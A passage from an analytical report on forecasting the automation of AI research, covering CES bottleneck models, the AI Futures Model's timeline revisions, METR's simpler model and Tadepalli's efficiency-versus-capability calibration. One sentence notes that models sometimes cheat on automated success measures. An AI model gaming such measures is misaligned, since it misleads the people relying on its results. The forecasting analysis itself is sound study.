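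Another reply is that the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking. In Jones and Tonetti's data, American businesses automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and the computer industry about 4%. At Anthropic, the share of research led by Claude rose from almost none to about a quarter in six months. If that pace continued, the share it didn't lead would halve every 14 months. Each halving doubles the ceiling at σ = 0 and raises it about sixfold at σ = 0.61. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which growth can still explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that recent automation of AI research has probably been fast enough. Six months of data is too little to tell whether the pace will last, and the apple-picking model gives a reason to expect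 the remaining tasks to be harder.

Even if some research tasks always need people, research could speed up a lot before those tasks limit it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that, in the wider economy, the temporary gains would be massive even if people kept large areas of work for themselves. If 5% of research tasks always need people, the ceiling at σ = 0 is still 20 times the starting level, provided staff can move to those tasks.

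In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) questions whether AI needs to be good at choosing problems. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics without showing much ability to ask deep questions or invent new fields. Patel argues that this limitation matters less in AI research, because mathematicians mainly want understanding, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter. Persistently trying ideas from neighbouring fields could achieve a lot if a computer can test which ones work.

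Cindy Wu, a critic of the essay, objected that defining the measure of success is most of the work, and that models will exploit a badly chosen one. Patel's reply, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), lists measures he thinks are hard to dispute, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether an AI trained only on pre-1700 writing could work out general relativity. He adds that good methods tend to generalise, as the transformer did beyond translation, the task it was designed for.

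The first of these measures already guides pretraining, so Patel is right that companies can check an important part of AI research automatically. Models sometimes cheat on such measures, but Jaffe and Sherburn's auditor found no cheating in the final submissions of the newest models. The cost of checking is a harder problem, because a company may have to pay for a full-scale run to be sure that a new pretraining method works. Someone still has to decide which methods to test this way, and a wrong choice can waste months of computing.

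## The AI Futures Model, in which the limiting input changes over time

The hardest part of AI research to automate may change as a company automates more of it. While people write most of the code, engineers' time is scarce. If AI writes the code, the company can prepare more experiments than its chips can run, so choosing among them matters more. The AI Futures Model, released by the AI Futures Project in December 2025, models this sequence by combining time horizons, compute and the difficulty of new ideas in one set of equations. Each limits progress most at a different stage.

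The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second stage concerns research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. It ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the company's best researcher. At that point the company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. The third stage ends with superintelligence, an AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. The same equations apply throughout, so the limiting input changes gradually.

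### From time horizons to an Automated Coder

The forecasters start with METR's trend in time horizons. They convert release dates into effective compute by simulating how effective compute would have grown if people had done all the research. They then extend the trend to the horizon they think an Automated Coder needs. In the first version of the model, Eli Lifland's median estimate of that horizon was 125 work-years, and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's was three.

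The result is an amount of effective compute, and the date depends on when a company will have that much. If chip supplies grow more slowly after 2030, the Automated Coder arrives later, even though the horizon it needs hasn't changed. The Automated Coder arrives sooner if AI speeds up software progress.

The model doesn't use the time horizon for anything else. An S-shaped curve gives the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. The forecasters fit this curve to their estimate of how much AI already helps programmers, and make it reach 100% at the Automated Coder's level of effective compute. An ordinary S-curve would only approach 100%, so theirs levels off at 105%, a figure that METR considers somewhat arbitrary.

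A CES function then combines people and AI into coding labour:

L_C = [average over tasks of (H_i + η_i × I_i)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −2

H_i is the human labour on task i, I_i is the inference compute the company uses on it, and η_i (eta) is how much coding each unit of that compute does. η_i is zero until effective compute passes the threshold at which AI can do the task. It then becomes positive and keeps rising, so AI gets more efficient at the tasks it already does.

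With ρ at −2, the elasticity between coding tasks is one-third, so the tasks that AI can't do limit total coding labour. If AI does half of the tasks in unlimited quantity and the engineers move to the other half, coding labour rises at most 2.8-fold. At 90% automation the limit is 32-fold, and at 100% this limit disappears. Most of the gain from automating code therefore comes near the end of the first stage.

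### When experiments become scarce

Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many useful experiments the company can run, which the model calls experiment throughput:

X = [γ × (K^0.65)^ρ + (1 − γ) × (L_C^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

K is experiment compute and γ is its weight. The exponent of 0.5 is a duplication penalty, so having 100 times as many coders is worth the same as having coders who work ten times as fast. Compute also has diminishing returns, with an exponent of 0.65. The elasticity between the two inputs is 0.87, within the range of 0.83 to 1 that Davidson considers plausible.

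A hand calculation with equal weights shows how the relative value of the inputs changes as coding labour grows.

| Coding labour | Throughput | Effect of 10 times more coding labour | Effect of 10 times more experiment compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 100 times | 2.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 times | 6.7 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

*Experiment throughput relative to the start, and the factor by which each addition multiplies it*

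At the start, a tenfold increase in coding labour raises throughput about as much as a tenfold increase in chips. After coding labour has grown 10,000-fold, another tenfold increase raises throughput by only 40%, while a tenfold increase in chips would raise it by 160%. Compute is then the tighter constraint, but at this elasticity more coding labour always adds some throughput.

With unlimited coding labour and the same chips, throughput in this example would be 87 times its starting level. The model includes the compute bottleneck, but the forecasters had to guess its strength. Their 90% interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to about 200 times. At the bottom of that range, automating all coding would barely matter, whereas at the top, compute would hardly limit research until long after the Automated Coder arrived.

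The AI Futures Model also uses preset shares of the company's compute for training, experiments and AI coders. A real company with more code than it could test would probably move chips from coding to experiments, which would somewhat ease the shortage of compute for experiments.

### Research taste and the condition for an explosion

Research taste multiplies the value of each experiment. The forecasters give the median researcher a taste of 1. In the December version, the best researcher in a thousand had a taste of 3.7, so this person would make as much progress from 100 experiments as the median researcher would from 370.

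AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations on the human scale each time effective compute grows tenfold. AI takes over from the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's overall taste is an average, so the early gains are small. By hand calculation, an AI with the taste of the median researcher raises the average by only 12%, because it replaces only the weaker half of the staff. An AI with the taste of the best researcher raises it 3.4-fold. Using an average probably understates the influence of the best researchers, since they often set the direction for everyone else.

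The remaining equations are

Ṡ = S^(1−β) × T × X and E = C × S

S is software efficiency, T is research taste, X is experiment throughput, C is training compute and E is effective compute. The exponent β, written as 1 − φ in the first section, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Better software raises effective compute, which improves AI's research taste, and better taste improves software further.

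The question is whether this loop can accelerate without more chips or more coding labour. Suppose AI does all the research and T grows as E^m. With X and C fixed, the growth rate of software is

Ṡ/S = c × S^(m−β)

where c is a constant. The growth rate rises only if m is larger than β. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity: AI's judgement improves faster than ideas get harder to find, so progress accelerates from better judgement alone.

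Lifland's December median values were 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β. Each doubling of taste then takes

2^(β/m − 1) = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) = 1.2

times as long as the one before. In this median case, the loop slows down by itself. But the inputs are very uncertain, and successive doublings got faster in 38% of Lifland's simulations. In 17%, they sped up at least as much as in the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast, where each doubling took about 70% as long as the last.

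The value of β is fairly optimistic, since it implies that software efficiency doubles 3.2 times for each doubling of cumulative research effort. This figure isn't directly comparable with the estimates of r in the ideas-based models, because research effort here includes taste and compute as well as labour. The pessimism in the median case comes from m. The forecasters estimated how quickly taste improves from how fast AI had passed through the human range on other measures, which is weak evidence about the ability to choose experiments.

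The formula for taste also extrapolates far beyond the human range. It gives an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher a taste of 45, and nobody knows whether experiments that much better exist. The model caps taste, but the cap has little effect near the human range.

The model also leaves out the possibility that taste depends on experiments, because it ties taste only to effective compute. Researchers learn what works partly by trying things, and some of this knowledge goes out of date as methods change. If AI has to learn the same way, a shortage of experiment compute would slow the growth of taste as well as throughput.

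Progress can still be fast without a taste-only singularity, because training and experiment compute keep growing and automated coders keep improving. In Lifland's December simulations, superintelligence followed the Automated Coder within a year 26% of the time and within three years 43% of the time. He raised the three-year figure to 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's contributions to chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

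### Why the date moved by three to five years

For comparison with *AI 2027*, Lifland calculated when a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, would arrive under the new model. With every parameter at its median, the date was December 2031. The original horizon-extension model gave January 2027 if doublings in the time horizon sped up and September 2028 if they didn't, so the new date was about three to five years later.

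| Change | Approximate delay in years |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 |
| Less help from AI before full coding automation | 2 |
| Slower growth in compute and human staff | 1 |
| Experiment compute as a separate input | 1 |

*Why the new model's date was five years later than the accelerating version of the old one*

The two-year item has several causes. Like Lifland's May 2025 revision, the new model includes diminishing returns to research. It also gives AI a smaller effect between today and the arrival of the superhuman coder. About half of that reduction came from fixing the coding error, and the rest from a less optimistic way of interpolating between those two points.

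Only about one of the five years came from updating parameters such as the horizon trend. Most of the rest came from limits that the first model had treated lightly or left out, such as slower growth in compute and the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. A forecast based only on autonomy can therefore be years too early even if its horizon trend is right.

For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that some newspapers reported this delay as if the forecasters had once been confident of 2027 because they compared an old mode, the single most likely year, with a new median.

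These personal forecasts include large adjustments to the model's results. In January, Lifland forecast the Automated Coder about a year and a half later, and AI that matches top experts about a year and a half earlier, than the model's results with his parameters. Each adjustment was larger than the delay from adding experiment compute to the model.

### One parameter that moves the date by two decades

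METR found that a single assumption, the value of the doubling difficulty growth factor, could move the date from 2028 to 2049. At a value of 1, each doubling of the time horizon requires effective compute to grow by the same number of orders of magnitude. At 0.9, each doubling requires 10% fewer orders of magnitude than the one before.

A hand calculation shows why this matters so much. It starts from an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours, a fifth of the 12-hour 50% horizon that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. It uses the forecasters' spring 2026 estimates of the doubling time and holds the growth rate of effective compute constant.

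| Horizon needed | First doubling | Constant doublings | Each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 work-years | 4.5 months | 6.3 years | 3.1 years |
| 1 work-year | 4 months | 3.2 years | 2.1 years |

*Time until agents reach the horizon*

The curve's shape moves the date by three years with the longer horizon but by only one with the shorter. The difference can be much larger in the full model because compute grows more slowly after 2030. Later doublings that fall in those years take longer, which pushes the next ones into a period of still slower growth. With Kokotajlo's December parameters, which included a lower horizon requirement, constant doublings delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

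Kokotajlo and Lifland have a theoretical reason to expect the curve to bend upward. Some future AI will presumably be better than people at coding tasks of every length. On the natural definition, such an AI has an infinite time horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when the bend begins. An exponential could hold until 2035 and then give way to a sudden jump, so the argument is little help in choosing between 2028 and 2049.

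### The April 2026 revision

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The trend looked faster after they switched to METR's Time Horizon 1.1 and added new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5.

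Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon an Automated Coder needs from three work-years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change had a small effect. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the lower requirement saves only two or three months, while the faster doubling time saves about ten.

The revision also drew on evidence from outside the model. By early February, nine months after the release of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, its annualized revenue exceeded $2.5 billion. Kokotajlo and colleagues judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, and that at this pace the Automated Coder would arrive in 2028. They still considered the horizon trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI would automate coding.

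### Coding uplift as an anchor

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had added coding uplift and company revenue to the time horizon as ways to estimate the effective compute required for an Automated Coder, and they gave uplift the most weight. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls the time horizon's weaknesses "huge", partly because they weren't sure that any finite horizon would be enough.

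Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so Lifland and colleagues extrapolate the part above 1:

u − 1 = (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is today's uplift, t is the time from now and d is the doubling time of the part above 1. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

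t = 5 × log₂(19/1) = 21 months

That gives May 2028, counting from August 2026. Kokotajlo based the first two values partly on surveys of Anthropic staff and partly on the opinions of other forecasters. The calculation is simple enough that readers can try other values.

| Change to Kokotajlo's values | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 1.04 today, near his lower bound | 44 | April 2030 |
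| Uplift of 4 today | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 for the Automated Coder | 25 | September 2028 |

The dates span less than three years, compared with the 21-year range from changing the horizon curve. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 adds only four months. But this comparison makes the uplift method look better than it is, because every row assumes steady exponential growth. The part of the uplift above 1 has to double more than four times to reach the threshold, and nobody has much evidence that it will keep doubling at the same rate.

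In the full model, uplift grows faster as the share of coding tasks left to people approaches zero. Far from that point, its growth is close to exponential. Lifland and colleagues therefore think acceleration matters less for uplift than for time horizons.

The full model also has no separate input for the Automated Coder's uplift. Its coding equations have three unknowns: how much AI helps today, how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, and the level of capability at which AI can do them all. The forecasters estimate today's help directly. When they use time horizons or revenue, they set the capability level from an outside trend. When they use uplift, they instead specify how fast it is growing now, and the equations determine the capability level. The resulting uplift for the Automated Coder is 32 in the median case. They think the true figure is somewhat lower, because the model leaves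 out that companies can also use AI to do coding tasks in less efficient ways than people would.

### Revenue, and agreement between the anchors

The revenue method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, described earlier. The AI Futures Project found that the leading AI developer's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters extend this relationship to the level of revenue they think would correspond to an Automated Coder. Because the method ties revenue to capability rather than to calendar time, a slowdown in building data centres or a speedup from automated research changes the forecast date.

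The index was rising by about 15 points a year, which implies that annual revenue was growing tenfold each year. The forecasters expected that pace to slow and used a current growth rate of five- to sevenfold. At those rates, a tenfold error in the revenue threshold moves the date by 14 to 17 months. Revenue also depends on how much compute a company uses to serve customers and how much profit it takes, so by itself it is a poor measure of coding ability. However, it does show what customers pay for real work.

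All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, and Kokotajlo considered this a reason for somewhat more confidence. It is a fairly weak reason, because the same people chose the parameters for every method and each method relies on the same projection of effective compute. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. They tried to choose values without looking at the results, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before setting his uplift values.

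The August version mainly displays the capabilities index instead of effective compute, because the forecasters had come to doubt that a single amount of training compute could determine what an AI can do. But the index in their model is only a rescaling of effective compute. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points, and software progress adds further points. The change avoids a misleading name, but the model still can't represent two systems with equal effective compute and different abilities.

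### The August 2026 forecasts

The three forecasters' own predictions for the Automated Coder still differed considerably.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

*August 2026 forecasts for the Automated Coder, if companies go as fast as is technically feasible*

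The early dates are close together, but the late ones are 40 years apart. Kokotajlo mostly accepted the model's output, moving it only one month earlier because he judged that events were now moving about 75% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes and a shortage of training data. His earlier experience supports some caution, since he had forecast the superhuman coder later than his *AI 2027* model did, and by August he considered the later date more accurate.

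Brendan Halstead also thought the model was overconfident, and reduced its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. One concern was that AI's technical skill might improve faster than its judgement or its reliability in doing what people want. If those weaknesses became the main reason that engineers couldn't hand over their work, the growth of uplift would slow, and the limiting factor would be something other than the model's inputs.

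The August version also models the period after the Automated Coder differently. Earlier versions assumed that a better algorithm improved the company's best AI immediately, but the company must first use the algorithm to train a new model. The August version includes this delay, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts.

The estimates of research taste moved the other way. Preliminary results from the group P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 was about as good as human experts at choosing experiments on problems with checkable answers. Lifland raised the estimated rate of improvement in AI's taste from 2.1 to 2.3, and the estimated taste of a top researcher relative to the median from 3.7 to 4.

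These small revisions bring the model closer to meeting the condition for a taste-only singularity. m is proportional to the first number and to the logarithm of the second. If β is still 0.315, m rises from 0.248 to about 0.29, so each doubling of taste takes 7% longer than the last instead of 20%. Kokotajlo's values were 3 and 4, which give an m of about 0.38 and make each doubling take about 11% less time than the last. The two colleagues fall on opposite sides of the threshold because of one estimate, for which there was little direct evidence. The hand calculation leaves out the new training delay, which would slow both cases.

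The forecasters soon thought their August forecasts were too late. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in 2027. This followed evidence of an acceleration that had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's August version of the model.

### METR's simpler model

In February 2026 METR published the simpler model whose S-curve for automation appeared earlier in this report. It drops the time horizon, treats research taste and coding as one kind of work, and has eight parameters instead of 33. Thomas Kwa, who wrote it, had found the AI Futures Model hard to understand and too sensitive to a quantity he considered poorly defined. He thought rough estimates of uplift could narrow down the date of automation better than guesses about the shape of the horizon curve.

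The S-curve gives f, the share of AI research that AI can do, at each level of effective compute. A second equation gives software progress:

Ṡ = [L / (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is human labour, C is compute and S is software efficiency. Effective compute is C × S. The exponents α and ζ measure the returns to labour and compute. Dividing L by 1 − f represents people moving to the tasks AI can't do.

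Kwa deliberately made several cautious choices. Automated tasks can't substitute for human ones, and the automated share f never reaches 100%, so people remain a bottleneck. f also rises smoothly with effective compute, with no special acceleration at long horizons. A less cautious choice is to combine labour and compute in a Cobb-Douglas function, so that neither puts a fixed ceiling on progress. Kwa argues that this hardly matters because the ratio between them changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 during the period.

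He assumed that compute would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more slowly, and that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year at the start of 2026. AI could do between a quarter and a half of AI research at that point. In the median simulation, AI can do 99% of AI research in 2032. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level, even though AI never does all of the research.

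A hand calculation gives a similar date. If automation follows an S-curve and effective compute grows steadily, the ratio of automated to human tasks grows by a constant factor each year. If automation was 20% in January 2025 and 37.5% in January 2026, the middle of METR's range, the ratio rose from 0.25 to 0.6, or 2.4-fold. At that rate it reaches 99, or 99% automation, in late 2031. If automation was below 20% in January 2025, it has risen faster and the date comes sooner. A date of 2049 is therefore hard to reconcile with even crude estimates of recent uplift, unless automation becomes much harder later.

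In METR's model, compute growth contributes more to the speedup than automation does, even though experiment compute isn't a hard ceiling. With the middle values of the model's parameters, α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69. Going from 50% to 99% automation gives each remaining task 50 times as many people, but raises research output only 2.3-fold. Three years of compute growth at 2.6-fold a year raise it about sevenfold.

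The date of 99% automation depends most on β and on v, the steepness of the S-curve. If β is 0.9, so that ideas get harder to find nearly as fast as software improves, the date is 2034. It falls after 2036 only if β is high and automation also responds slowly to effective compute. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it. That conclusion goes further than his evidence, because most of the parameter ranges are educated guesses and AI did too little research before 2025 for a proper test against past data.

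Kwa intends the model to forecast dates, not the length of takeoff. If AI's research taste becomes far better than any person's, each experiment could yield much more progress, and AI could advance faster after 2032 than his equations imply.

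## Whether autonomy or the cost of running AI researchers binds first

METR's simple model leaves out the cost of running AI researchers. It assumes that once AI can do a task, the company has all the AI labour the task needs. The ideas-based models count AI labour, but they let any kind of researcher replace any other. In such a model, a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

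That example comes from Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Tadepalli finds the implication implausible, so the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* has two separate limits. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, which depends on how long agents can work alone. Efficiency is how much research AI produces on those tasks per unit of inference compute. An AI that writes better code at the same cost counts as more efficient, although most people would call it more capable.

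### Why neither is enough alone

Suppose a company has a fixed research staff, L, and AI labour worth X human researchers. X is inference compute multiplied by efficiency, so on a fixed stock of chips it grows only when efficiency does. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, research effort is

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^ρ + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. Tadepalli uses *GATE*'s value of 0.61.

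| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 10 times the staff | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| 80% | 9.9 | 32 | 52 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 960 |

*Research effort relative to the staff working alone, by hand calculation*

The top row, where only efficiency improves, shows the weak-link problem again. A hundredfold increase in AI labour raises research effort from 4.3 to just 5.8, because people still have to do half of the tasks.

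In the first column, only capability improves. Going from 80% to 99% automation adds almost nothing to total labour, which never exceeds 11 times the staff, because the company has to spread the same compute over more tasks. Past 91% automation in this example, there is so little AI labour per task that some people should go back to tasks AI can already do.

### The condition for an explosion

Ideas also get harder to find, so research effort has to keep growing for progress to accelerate. Tadepalli assumes that efficiency rises as a power of the level of AI technology, with exponent η (eta), while the share of tasks left to people falls as a power, with exponent μ (mu). An explosion on fixed chips and with a fixed staff then requires two returns to be above 1:

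r_E = λη/β and r_C = λμ/[(1 − σ)β]

λ is the duplication penalty, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The efficiency return, r_E, is the r of the ideas-based models, applied to the cost of running AI. The capability return, r_C, is the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles when cumulative research doubles once. The lower of the two eventually determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and a high value for one can't make up for a low value for the other.

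In this model, people always keep some tasks, but an explosion is still possible if their share shrinks fast enough. The model is easier to test than one that begins with full automation because companies can measure the speed of automation now.

Nobody can measure the exponents separately, since "the level of AI technology" has no natural unit. But over a period of steady growth the unit cancels out, which leaves

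r_E = g_ν / g_R and r_C = g_α / [(1 − σ) × g_R]

where g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency, g_α is the rate at which the human-only share shrinks, and g_R is the growth rate of research inputs.

### From a time horizon to a share of tasks

The hard part is estimating g_α, because no public list of AI research tasks shows which ones AI can do. Anthropic has catalogued its own research but published only totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizons and assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. The automated share is then the share of all working hours spent on tasks shorter than the horizon.

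That share depends on how research work divides between short and long tasks. Tadepalli assumes that above four hours the lengths follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of work in tasks longer than T falls as a power of T:

1 − α = (share of work above four hours) × (h/4)^(−k)

h is the horizon in hours and k is the tail index. A higher k means that very long tasks account for less of the work. With k at 1.31, doubling the horizon multiplies the share left to people by 2^(−1.31), or 0.40, so each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work, whatever the horizon was before.

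g_α equals k times the growth rate of the horizon. Part of that growth came from larger training runs, which would stop getting larger on a fixed stock of chips. Only the 46% of the growth that Tadepalli attributes to software therefore counts towards an explosion.

### The calibration

The calibration has six inputs. The three growth rates are natural logarithms of the yearly multiple, so 0.92 means efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year.

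| Input | Central value | Range | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 45% |
| Growth of research staff | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 11% |
| Growth of time horizons | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | about 0% |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 1% |
| Tail index, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 2% |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |

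*The last column shows how much of the uncertainty about an explosion would disappear if that input alone were known*

The two returns follow directly:

r_E = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

r_C = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Tadepalli gets 3.45 for the second quantity, which means each doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling set by human-only tasks about 11-fold. It also makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to keep progress from slowing.

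Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times. The 95% interval for the efficiency return is 0.45 to 2.52, and for the capability return it is 0.60 to 8.22, so neither is reliably above 1. Efficiency and capability both improve fast enough (a return above 1) in 49% of draws, only capability does in 37%, only efficiency does in 7%, and neither does in 7%. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of draws.

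The central estimate of 3.45 is more favorable to capability than the median draw of 2.01, because the ranges for k and σ extend much further below their central values than above them. Even at the central estimate, an explosion would start slowly, because with an efficiency return of 1.07 and no duplication penalty, each doubling of efficiency would take about 96% as long as the one before.

### Why 49% isn't a probability

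Tadepalli chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, so they don't show how likely each value is. In the simulation, σ is as likely to be near 0 as near 0.8, though nobody has estimated it for AI research. The simulation also assumes the model is correct, and most of its data describe AI development before AI did much of the research.

The result also depends on how Tadepalli combined four estimates of efficiency growth.

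| Evidence | Yearly gain | Weight | Efficiency return from this source alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Pretraining of language models | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Training for image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Pretraining gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

With equal weights, the efficiency return falls to 0.92. By hand calculation, it would then be above 1 in about 42% of draws instead of 56%, so both conditions could hold in at most 42%. Giving running costs half the weight is sensible, because they determine how many AI researchers a company can afford, but that choice also determines whether the central estimate is above or below the threshold.

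The range for efficiency growth is also too narrow. Its width is based on the average uncertainty within each source, not on how much the sources disagree, so the lowest estimate, 0.09, lies far outside it. That estimate comes from the study that retrained old language models to see which gains needed larger scale. It measures efficiency in training models rather than running them, but of the three training estimates it is arguably the most relevant to a company with no new chips.

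### How fast running costs are falling

Efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, and the other five inputs together account for 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency growth and the other inputs. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produce an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Horizon growth hardly affects whether this model predicts an explosion, because its range is narrow and the capability return is usually well above the level an explosion requires. If horizons doubled every 196 days instead of every 131, the central capability return would still be 2.3. Refining METR's trend could still teach forecasters a great deal about the date of automation.

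The most heavily weighted evidence on efficiency comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). The paper multiplies past prices per token by the number of tokens models used on benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025. It focuses on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition should keep their prices close to the cost of computing. The price of achieving a given score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell 4.6-fold a year. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the paper attributes a 3.2-fold annual fall to better algorithms, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

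This figure comes from 35 data points, each for a model that offered a new best combination of price and score when it appeared. Across all 72 points for open-weight models, the price of a given score fell only 1.2-fold a year. Cheaper hardware alone would have lowered it more, which leaves a factor of 0.85 for algorithms and implies that they got slightly worse. Gundlach and colleagues reasonably prefer the first figure, since a buyer would choose the cheapest model that is good enough, and developers of the other models may have been aiming for speed or different skills.

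Science questions are a poor substitute for research, though. Of the three benchmarks, the closest to research work is SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software problems. It had too few open-weight results for an estimate. Across all models on the price-performance frontier, the yearly gain on it was about 3.3-fold after adjusting for hardware, but the interval ran from 0.5 to 22.5, so the data are consistent with no progress.

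Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Although a fixed level of skill gets cheaper over time, the newest skills come from larger models that reason for longer. Tadepalli's model applies one efficiency level to every automated task. If the tasks AI has only recently learned are much more expensive than the rest, a company that automates quickly will need more compute than the model implies, and running costs will limit it sooner.

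Research staff growth, the second most important input, has a similar problem. Tadepalli uses headcounts at leading companies since late 2022, which grew about 2.4-fold a year. But the training estimates cover roughly a decade from 2012, and the price data come from open models, many of them made by other companies. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the sector grew only about 23% a year. Neither headcount matches the efficiency data well, and using the sector-wide figure would raise the efficiency return from 1.07 to 4.4, a difference larger than the width of the simulation's interval.

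Tadepalli suggests that regulators who want to prevent an explosion could slow efficiency gains, because a cut of about 6% would bring the central return to 1. That may be the right target in principle, but nobody can yet measure the return accurately enough to know whether a 6% cut would be far too little or unnecessary.

### Autonomy now, running costs later

The two returns show which limit matters in the end, but a different limit can bind today. If AI can do only the 26% of Anthropic's research that it led in August 2026, the tasks left to humans cap research at 2.2 times what the staff could do alone, and autonomy is clearly the binding constraint.

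Running costs become the tighter limit once the ceiling from human-only tasks is higher than the total supply of labour:

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) > 1 + X/L

This happens at 83% automation if AI labour is worth 100 times the staff, and at 93% if it is worth 1,000 times the staff. So even if Tadepalli is right that efficiency decides whether there is an explosion, a company would first have to automate most of its research.

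How soon it gets there depends on how horizons are converted into the share left to people. With k at 1.31 and horizons doubling every 131 days, that share shrinks exponentially at a rate of 2.5 a year, and would fall from 74% to 7% in about a year. But automation was slower in Anthropic's figures. According to Chan and colleagues, the AI-led share took five months to rise from 1% to 26%, so the share left to people fell from 99% to 74%, a rate of 0.70 a year. At that rate, the fall from 74% to 7% would take about three and a half years.

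Putting 0.70 into the formula for the capability return, and again counting only the 46% from software, gives

r_C = (0.70 × 0.46) / (0.39 × 0.86) = 0.96

This is below 1 and below the efficiency return. Five months of evidence from one company isn't enough to overturn the calibration, and the human-only share may fall faster once agents can do the longer tasks that make up most of the work. Still, Tadepalli considers the finding that efficiency is the likely bottleneck more robust than the 49% figure, and the only direct measurement of automation is evidence against that finding.

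### Whether 96 tasks can stand for all research

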